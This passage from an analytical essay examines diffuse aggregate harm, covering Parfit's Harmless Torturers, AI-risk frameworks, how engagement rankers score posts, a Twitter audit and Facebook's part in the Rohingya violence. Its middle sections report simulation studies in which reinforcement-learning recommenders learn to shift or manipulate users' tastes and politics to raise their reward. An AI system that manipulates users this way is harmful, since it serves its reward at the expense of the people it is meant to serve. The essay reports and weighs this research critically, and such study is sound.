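Parfit concluded that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice. If it could not, the pain after the first press would be no worse than at the start, the pain after the second would be no worse than after the first, and so on. "No worse than" seems to carry over from one step to the next, so the pain after a thousand presses would be no worse than at the start, which is absurd. Parfit added that anyone who instead denies that "no worse than" carries over must still accept that acts can be wrong because of their combined effects.

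Parfit was less sure why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. One explanation is that each adds a large total amount of pain, spread in tiny amounts over a thousand people. But suppose that only one torturer turns up, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, with the same effect as on any other day. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the total pain he adds cannot explain why the others act wrongly. In 1984 Parfit therefore preferred an explanation based on what the torturers do as a group. He abandoned it in the 1988 draft, where he asks how it could matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other torturers or from a flash of lightning that has set off the machines.

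Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a single platform. One company makes all the rankings that a user sees on Instagram. If those rankings do harm, the company is like a torturer who turns one victim's switch a thousand times, and we can hold it responsible for the sum of its own acts without a theory of group wrongdoing. The Harmless Torturers are a better model for people who post infuriating videos, for advertisers, and for several platforms that each slightly reduce the same person's sleep.

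Kagan tried to explain why small contributions are wrong without appealing to groups. He argued that each act in such cases has a chance of making a difference. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered. Kagan extended this argument to imperceptible increases in pain. If a victim reports feeling fine before the first torturer presses a button and reports agony after the last one does, the report must change at some press, and any torturer might be the one who triggers the change.

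The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that some harms have no trigger. A man can go bald one hair at a time without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. Pain may similarly get worse over many steps without getting worse at any exact one, and a change in what the victim reports need not mean that the pain changed at that moment. In such cases, nobody has a chance of causing the decisive step because there isn't one. Kagan's argument can also fail where triggers exist. If a shop throws away unsold chickens and mostly ignores small changes in sales, one purchase may have much less effect than the average suggests. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects the appeal to expected consequences made by Kagan and others.

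The seriousness of the total in the tail calculation depends on whether the cutoff marks a real event or is a line that researchers drew. Each of the 597,000 extra people beyond the cutoff was already close to it and got worse by only 0.1 standard deviations. Crossing it is a disaster if it marks the point at which someone attempts suicide. If it is a score on a questionnaire, crossing it may change little except the person's diagnosis, and the calculation is just another way of describing a slight loss to everybody.

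Some philosophers accept that small burdens are real but deny that any number of them can outweigh a grave harm to one person. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience, but most people agree that the station should free him however many are watching. John Taurek went further and denied that numbers matter in themselves even when the harms are equal. Parfit (1978) attacked Taurek's view in *Innumerate Ethics*.

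Defenders of summing usually reply with a chain of comparisons. A million people each suffering slightly less than a torture victim seems worse than one person being tortured. If each step down in severity adds enough people, the chain ends with a vast number of trivial discomforts that are together worse than the torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends this conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Anyone who rejects it has to say which step in the argument fails.

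Refusing to add up small effects across people would stop critics of feeds from calling slight sadness in a billion users a tragedy, but it would also stop the company from claiming that a billion users' mild enjoyment makes up for a teenager's death. This refusal is much less plausible for risks than for discomforts. As Parfit observed, one can reasonably doubt that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but a very small chance is still a chance. The strongest cases of diffuse harm would therefore be those in which a feed slightly raised the risk of something terrible.

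### Accounts written for AI

AI researchers have several names for harm that builds up or happens without a malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every risk into accidents and misuse. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped cause the war even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still debate this, and they use the case more as an illustration than as evidence.

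Structural risk overlaps with diffuse harm but differs from it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one person's or company's behaviour would often leave a structural risk about the same. Feeds would fit that description if a platform that gave up engagement ranking simply lost its users to a rival. If the company could remove the harm by changing its own objective, the harm would be diffuse but not structural. Structural risks can also cause harm that isn't diffuse. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best-documented AI case, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 after engineers, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off its emergency brake.

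Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm by who suffers them. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against one person, that is individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone the system treats this way. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats people equally, and Smuha argues that it goes beyond any sum of individual harms. By these definitions, diffuse aggregate harm can be collective, as with extra cases of depression, or societal, as with a manipulated election.

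Smuha's evidence is three examples (facial recognition, voter manipulation and automated decisions by public officials) and an analogy with environmental law. One release of waste may do almost no harm to a river, but years of releases ruin it, and no single neighbour loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The analogy explains well why individual complaints might fail to stop a diffuse harm. It is weaker on measurement, as Smuha acknowledges, because officials can test water for a chemical but have no comparable test for the health of a democracy.

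In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) presents an "accumulative" hypothesis about existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. On this hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI could weaken economies, governments and public trust over many years, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." Most writers on existential risk instead picture a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

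Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread and grow through connected parts, and with a scenario set in 2040. In the scenario, AI has already destroyed many jobs, spread surveillance and filled the media with fakes. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust each other or their governments, and they riot and eventually go to war. The scenario shows how such a collapse might happen but provides no evidence that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Kasirzadeh also calls for simulations to test the idea.

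Diffuse aggregate harm need not end in collapse. A feed could add the same number of cases of depression every year for 50 years while markets remained stable and power grids kept running. The total harm would be serious, but it would never suddenly become obvious. An official watching for signs of approaching collapse, as Kasirzadeh recommends, could miss it.

Li and colleagues come closest to describing harm that has no endpoint. They expect safety assessments to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when those assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and they coined the term "trajectory neglect" for this error. They argue that slow harms are easier to miss because no single moment attracts attention, users' own circumstances also affect what happens to them, and researchers must decide which outcome to measure and for how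 long. Their main concern is chatbots, which can adapt to one person over many conversations. For example, a reviewer might approve every reply without seeing that the chatbot had gradually talked a user out of trusting anyone else.

Li and colleagues offer no new data but draw on earlier research on social media and chatbots, and they state that comparing the two does not prove equal effects. They write that the difficulty of detecting a slow harm is not evidence that the harm is absent, but this difficulty is not evidence of harm either, and without some safeguard their thesis could excuse any failure to find an effect. They partly provide a safeguard by requiring researchers to specify what would count as an adverse outcome and to separate correlation from cause. For example, they cite a four-week chatbot experiment in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured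 outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they might have used it more because they were already struggling.

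## How engagement ranking works and where it departs from what users want

Companies keep many details of their feed rankers private, but the general design is public. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described it in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the companies' publications and the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked.

### One request, step by step

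When someone opens a feed, the platform goes through roughly five steps before the first post appears.

1. A quick, rough program gathers candidates, cutting everything the user could see down to a few hundred posts.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that this user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. It works from how similar users responded to similar posts, and it measures similarity mainly by past behaviour.
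3. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.
4. Further rules adjust the order. For example, they stop one prolific poster from filling the screen and push down posts that probably contain hate speech.
5. The platform logs what the user does with each post, and engineers train later versions of the model on the log.

In symbols, the score of post *i* for user *u* is

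score(*u*, *i*) = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

where P(*a* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that the user takes action *a* on seeing the post, *w*ₐ is the weight of that action, and the sum runs over all the actions the ranker considers. The model learns the probabilities from data. At Facebook, people set the weights by hand.

Few users fill in surveys or press a thumbs-up button, but everybody either watches a video or scrolls past it, so the log contains much more data on viewing than on stated preferences. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed videos because they had orders of magnitude more of that data. Narayanan objects that such signals mostly record quick, automatic reactions. If a user lingers on an angry video and regrets it later, the log records only the time they spent on it.

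X, formerly Twitter, still ranked its main feed this way in 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January to publish the code and republish it every four weeks. The first release came on January 20, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and xAI made a major update to the published code, *x algorithm*, in May. The system takes candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 19 kinds of action. The ranker combines these probabilities in a weighted sum, with negative weights for actions that suggest the user dislikes a post. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code would settle complaints about whose posts X favours, partly because Grok's role in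 the ranking was unclear.

### A post the user would regret

Suppose a ranker has to choose between a cousin's wedding photos and a stranger's insulting post about the user's home town. The weights and probabilities here are invented.

| Action | Weight | Wedding photos: probability | Points | Insult: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Comment | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 10% | 1.00 |
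| Share | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Hide | −20 | 0.1% | −0.02 | 1% | −0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.53 | | 0.95 |

The insult ranks higher even if this user would spend twenty minutes arguing with the stranger and then wish she had never seen the post. This can happen even when every prediction in the table is exactly right, because the formula has no term for regret. The closest thing to one is the button for hiding a post, which people seldom press while they are busy replying. If she comments, the system will record her as someone who engages with posts like this one.

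The result depends heavily on the weight for comments. At any weight below 4.75, the wedding photos would win. Someone at the company has to choose that weight, and they can't work it out from data on what users click.

On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. A ranker therefore can't reliably predict what one person will do with one post, but it can accurately predict averages over millions of people.

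### When longer sessions mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy but measures their happiness by how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

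Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side, "system 1", and a side that thinks ahead, "system 2". They treat only what system 2 values as a benefit to the user. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and the time spent on any item would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

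An average session contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that system 2 wants, each with a net benefit of *v* − *W*. It then runs on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items that system 2 does not want, each of which costs *W*. So

- items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, moreishness has the following effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per session | Net benefit to the user |
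|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions double in length while the benefit falls to nothing, and then users suddenly quit. But sessions could also grow from 10 items to 11 because the content held system 2's interest for longer, and the benefit would then rise to 11. The platform could not distinguish these cases by session length.

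Moreish content is sometimes also better content. Suppose *v* rises steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The benefit then peaks at about 14.7, when sessions average 12 items, and falls to zero at about 30 items. Even if engagement had tracked users' interests so far, a company in this position could be wrong to push for more.

The model explains how a feed could waste its benefits better than it explains how a feed could leave people worse off. System 2 knows what an average visit is worth and keeps the user away if that value is negative, so on average nobody in the model is worse off for having the app. For a feed to do net harm, users would have to misjudge the value of their visits, or their use would have to harm other people. It is also debatable whether system 2's judgment should always prevail. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos may be wrong to call it a waste the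 next morning.

### An audit of Twitter's ranker

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

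The table gives the differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
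| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranker clearly favoured angry and partisan tweets, more strongly than users' choices of whom to follow could explain. It is less clear that the ranker went against what users wanted. Participants liked its selection very slightly better than the chronological one across all topics, and liked it less only for political tweets. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

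The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side. Asking users what they want can therefore reduce anger but still leave a feed one-sided, unless someone also decides to favour less hostile tweets.

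This third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and the engagement ranker had picked half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. Experiments that change people's feeds, covered later, address whether ranking changes political attitudes over weeks or months.

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate the total harm from the gap between engagement and value. They counted about 2.4 billion hours a day spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time annually. They then assumed that better recommendations would improve that time by 1%, a gain equivalent to a million years of healthy life each year. The 1% is a guess, and they thought the total could easily be a hundred times too high or too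 low. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented case of a company choosing the weights. In 2010 the company used a simple formula, EdgeRank, which multiplied a score for how close the user was to the poster by a weight for the type of post, and favoured newer posts. Machine learning later replaced it. In 2018 Facebook introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The change came too late to have contributed to the 2017 violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

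Narayanan pieced the MSI formula together from Facebook's descriptions and the leaked documents. According to him, it was a weighted sum of predicted actions, adjusted for the user's closeness to the poster. The adjustment supports the company's account of its motives, because a ranker optimized only for engagement would learn whether people prefer posts from friends, and engineers would not have needed to build that preference in by hand.

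The weights worked against that goal. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, so a 1% chance of a reshare added as much to a post's score as a 30% chance of a like. Comments were in the same category as reshares. In 2019 Facebook's staff found that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight of a comment high. Few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of that year, so the later weights are unclear.

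In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train a model that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". Posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad. When engineers used the model to rank bad posts lower, people saw less objectionable content but opened the app less often. The company adopted a weaker version instead.

These documents show that Facebook knew wide reach and harmful content were correlated, and that it limited at least one remedy that reduced visits. They are weaker evidence that MSI itself made the feed angrier. Viral posts might have been worse than average under the old ranking too, and the 2019 finding does not compare Facebook with a version that never made the change. Narayanan thinks that MSI had the opposite of its intended effect and that the 2020 correction may have backfired too, since divisive posts reliably get comments, but acknowledges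 that nobody can be sure about the correction without more documents.

### What producers learn

Ranking weights affect what people post as well as what they see. A former social media producer at Fox News said the network would "intentionally post content that would be divisive and elicit a lot of comments". American politicians became less civil on Twitter as they learned that incivility brought attention. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Producers responded with misleading or sexualized thumbnails, so the company switched to ranking by expected watch time. On TikTok, where watching a video to the end is a strong signal, clips under 15 seconds remained dominant after the company allowed longer ones.

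Producers have good reason to study the ranker, because a few successful posts bring most of their audience. Narayanan cites research in which the top fifth of an account's TikTok videos received 76% of its views, and its most popular video had on average 64 times as many views as its median one. Small differences in ranking can also have large effects on reach. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, making each user 10% less likely to see it had hardly any effect, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to about a tenth. The network is invented, but the simulation illustrates why users' feeds are less independent than they look to any one user.

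Adaptation by producers also complicates the Twitter audit. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because the ranker promotes them, some of that anger will appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison will understate the ranker's long-run effect. Users' choices of whom to follow have the same effect, since people often find accounts through the ranked feed. The size of either effect is unknown.

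Feeds of AI-generated videos could speed up this process. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a platform choosing from a vast supply of content to a party host who can bioengineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible. But the platforms they had in mind could show only what people had already made. A company that generates its own videos could produce hundreds of variants of whatever held people's attention yesterday, without waiting for producers to learn what the ranker promotes. It is unclear whether users would tire of these videos.

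### Do rankers learn to change their users?

The rankers described so far raise engagement by finding posts that suit the user. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a ranker could also raise engagement by changing the user. People with strong or extreme tastes may be easier to predict, so a ranker that could push users toward such tastes would get more clicks later.

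This worry applies mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. A ranker trained this way might show a post that does badly today if it makes tomorrow's posts do better. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, tested the idea on simulated users. Their tastes were represented as directions on a circle, and all of them started with roughly the same one. Users with certain other tastes behaved less randomly, so a ranker could increase its total reward by shifting users toward those tastes.

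Carroll and colleagues trained one ranker to maximize long-term engagement and another to maximize engagement on only the next choice. The long-term ranker moved users' tastes far from where they started and made them more alike. The short-term ranker moved them in the same direction, but less far. The long-term ranker produced more engagement per user (7.49 units, compared with 5.71), but its recommendations scored lower by users' original tastes (−0.08, compared with 1.99). Penalizing the long-term ranker for shifting tastes reduced its engagement to 5.28 and raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21.

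A penalty like this needs a standard for acceptable change, since people's tastes also develop for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues used two standards, the user's starting tastes and the tastes the user would develop if recommendations were random. They admit that neither fully captures what is good for people. For example, a ranker that kept a teenager's interests fixed for ten years would do well by the first standard.

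Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) applied the idea to politics in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their ranker made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on research with real users, they assumed that seeing the opposing side's articles makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's. The ranker first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half of the session showing them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not respond to this treatment, and the ranker gave them centrist articles.

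A crude rule that picked sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as much reward as the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to manipulation even though a harmless strategy would have done about as well. The same result could equally reassure a regulator, since a company might lose little by giving up the manipulation.

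These simulations show that a ranker can learn to manipulate users if doing so works and increases its reward. They cannot show that manipulation works on real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated people would respond. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted ranker would gain from manipulation, and they write that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, and they likewise warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not reflect the real world.

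### How far ahead real rankers look

Critics of Russell's claim point out that most rankers in use optimize for the short term. X's published formula adds up the probabilities of actions a user might take on the post in front of them, and has no obvious way to credit a post for making the user easier to please next month. Long-term effects are also hard to learn from. To measure how one recommendation changed a user over six months, a company would have to separate its effect from those of thousands of other recommendations and many changes to the app. Narayanan gives this difficulty as a reason why platforms rely on engagement.

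Making a system short-sighted can be a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary training mostly produced learners that didn't. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time and were copied, so cooperation often spread even though no learner had an incentive to look ahead. One common learning method produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

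Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news feed where each article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With the outer loop, the ranker's accuracy improved faster, but the ranker also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. This happened only once the ranker was right more than 60% of the time. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news feed.

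A company that tests several rankers and keeps the one that retains the most users is also running an outer loop. This loop is much weaker than the one Krueger and colleagues used, because the company compares a few versions over weeks, while they repeatedly selected among many learners. Measuring engagement over a longer period can also help users. In a year-long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it in the long run. A company that judged the change by its first few weeks would have annoyed its users and lost some of their attention.

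The objection may also become less true with time. Carroll and colleagues describe optimizing for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with work at YouTube and Meta. Even if it never becomes standard, a short-sighted ranker can still change people as a side effect, as Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation. A user whose tastes have narrowed is affected the same way whether or not the ranker had an incentive to narrow them. The distinction matters more to a regulator, because a ban on long-term optimization would remove the incentive to change people but would not stop a ranker from changing them as a side effect.

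## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

The gravest accusation against an engagement-driven feed is that Facebook's contributed to the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017, after years of hatred against them on Facebook. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, accepts that people used the platform to incite violence, but it is much less clear how much the ranker contributed.

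### From the first smartphones to the expulsion

The military government that ruled Myanmar until 2011 censored all publishing, and fewer than one person in 400 used the internet that year. By 2017 about a quarter of the population did, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), an investigation of Meta's part in the violence. Facebook grew from hundreds of thousands of users in Myanmar in 2014 to about 10 million in 2016 and 20 million in 2018. New phones usually came with the app, and shopkeepers often set up a profile for the customer. From July 2016, a scheme that Facebook ran with a state telecoms agency let people use a basic version without paying for data. For many people Facebook was the main or only source of online news.

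Serious violence began before most people in Myanmar were online. In 2012, fighting between Muslims and Rakhine Buddhists, whom the security forces at times supported, killed many people and destroyed thousands of homes. The International Crisis Group noticed inflammatory posts at the time but thought that too few people had internet access for the posts to have been decisive.

That argument was weaker by July 2014, when a false rumour spread on Facebook that two Muslim tea shop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, a well-known nationalist monk, shared it. Two people died in four days of riots, and the authorities blocked Facebook in the city.

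Amnesty International lists more than a dozen occasions between 2012 and June 2017 when activists, academics or journalists warned Facebook of the danger. In March 2015 the researcher Matt Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters. Over lunch, an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Myanmar, told staff that Facebook risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017.

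On August 25, 2017, an armed group called the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army attacked security posts in northern Rakhine. Myanmar's army responded by attacking the whole Rohingya population there, in what it called clearance operations. Soldiers, often with help from local civilians, killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine fled to Bangladesh.

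A year later, the UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, a panel of three experts, called the role of social media "significant". It had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had helped create a climate in which people were more receptive to calls for violence. It asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that the company would not provide data on the spread of hate speech. Irving's *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* describes how Facebook admitted on the day the report came out that it had been "too slow to act", and removed 18 accounts and 52 pages. One of the accounts belonged to the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

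In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR found that Facebook had become a means of spreading hate and causing harm, but added that the relationship between posts and offline harm "is not fully understood". Facebook conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

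### Propaganda, popular hatred and missing moderators

Accounts of Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar often merge four causes: covert propaganda by the army, hatred spread by monks and ordinary users, a shortage of moderators, and amplification by Facebook's ranking algorithm. The evidence for the first three is much better than the evidence for amplification.

The army's campaign is the best documented. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that hundreds of military personnel had created fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with hateful posts timed for peak viewing hours. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for use in court, published stronger proof in 2024 in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*. Its analysts examined posts made between July and December 2017 by 43 pages that Facebook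 removed in August 2018, most of them for misrepresenting who ran them.

The analysts found thousands of posts that met their definition of hate speech. They also found that the pages belonged to a single network with clear ties to the army. Many pages shared creators or administrators and often posted from the same IP addresses. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. This is good evidence of who posted the material, but it doesn't show how many people would have seen it under a different ranking method.

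Much of the hatred was open. The UN mission collected more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya. In one post, a meteorologist with 1.5 million followers urged people to unite against a "common enemy" at the country's western gate. The post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a group for supporters of Ma Ba Tha, the nationalist Buddhist movement to which Wirathu belonged. Interactions with the group's posts rose by 200% around August 24 and 25, 2017. The Rohingya militants attacked at that time, so people might have reacted to the news in this way under any ranking method.

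Popular hatred and propaganda are hard to separate completely, because the army designed its covert pages to look like ordinary ones and real users repeated what they read there. Other publishers mainly wanted money. Instant Articles, a programme Facebook introduced in Myanmar in 2016, paid websites according to the clicks and views their articles received. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, found that legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and many spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques.

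Some dangerous material spread without being ranked. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and warned Muslims that Buddhists were. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. Messenger delivers messages to the people the sender chooses, so a different feed would not have stopped these messages.

The shortage of moderators is also well established, although the exact numbers are disputed. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. The journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang reported that Facebook still had only five in April 2018, for 18 million users. Two months later, Facebook told US senators that it had added "dozens more" Burmese reviewers over the previous two years. It has never disclosed how many it had during the violence.

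The UN mission saw Facebook's moderation fail on a post about a human rights defender. The post called him a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and people commented that someone should kill him. The investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. A contact at the company got it removed several weeks later, but by then users had shared it more than 1,000 times. The investigators later found at least 16 copies.

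More moderators would have helped, but probably not enough. In July 2019 a Facebook employee estimated in an internal document that the company acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. That estimate was not specific to Myanmar, where the share was probably lower because Facebook had too few Burmese speakers.

### What is known about the ranker

Amnesty International makes the strongest case against the algorithm. It argues that Facebook's ranking and recommendation tools promoted the most engaging posts, that inflammatory posts about the Rohingya drew a lot of engagement, and that Facebook therefore actively spread incitement to violence. The UN mission did not examine the algorithms' role. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, told Amnesty that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked. BSR's assessment did not directly address them either.

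The argument therefore depends on testimony and on internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

| Evidence | Place and date | Type of evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers promoting peace, which users could add to hateful posts, made those posts more popular because the algorithm counted them as engagement | Myanmar, 2014 | An activist's account | The number of posts and the size of the effect |
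| The most inflammatory posts and comments appeared first | Myanmar, 2017 | An aid worker's memory, five years later | Whether the ranker favoured them or they were simply very common |
| More than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu came from "chaining", in which one video plays automatically after another | Myanmar, 2020 | Internal note | Whether the same thing happened in 2017 |
| Recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the occasions when users joined extremist groups | Germany, 2016 | Internal presentation, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* | Whether the tools had the same effect in Myanmar |
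| Removing the ranker's predictions of what users would pass on improved measures of misinformation and hate | Country not given, 2019 | Internal memo | The size of the effect and whether it applied in Myanmar |

The 2020 note is the best evidence that a Facebook algorithm promoted anti-Rohingya figures in Myanmar. It is especially damaging because the company had supposedly banned Wirathu two years earlier. But the 70% figure should be compared with the average for videos in Myanmar. If 70% of the video's views came from chaining (automatic play), its total views were about 3.3 times its views from other sources. Chaining also accounted for 40% or 53% of all the time that people in Myanmar spent on video (the note contains both figures). If views are proportional to viewing time, chaining multiplied a typical video's views by 1.7 to 2.1. On this rough estimate, the multiplier for Wirathu's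 video was between 1.6 and 2 times the average.

The claim that the ranker amplified hatred in 2017 is a reasonable inference. The ranker already rewarded engagement before its 2018 change, the UN mission found hateful posts with tens of thousands of interactions, and the later audit of Twitter in the United States found that engagement ranking favoured angry posts.

The inference indicates the direction of the effect but not its size, and there are reasons to think that much of the propaganda would have spread widely anyway. By the end of 2017 Min Aung Hlaing's official page had more than 1.3 million followers, who would have received his posts in a chronological feed too. A chronological feed also favours people who post often and at the right time of day, as the army's staff did. However, Rio found that the army and Ma Ba Tha used clickbait headlines and openly asked for likes and shares,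 apparently because they thought this could make the ranker distribute their posts more widely.

In a December 2019 memo, a Facebook employee asked what viral posts do in countries where many people are already prejudiced against an ethnic minority, and answered "we don't know".

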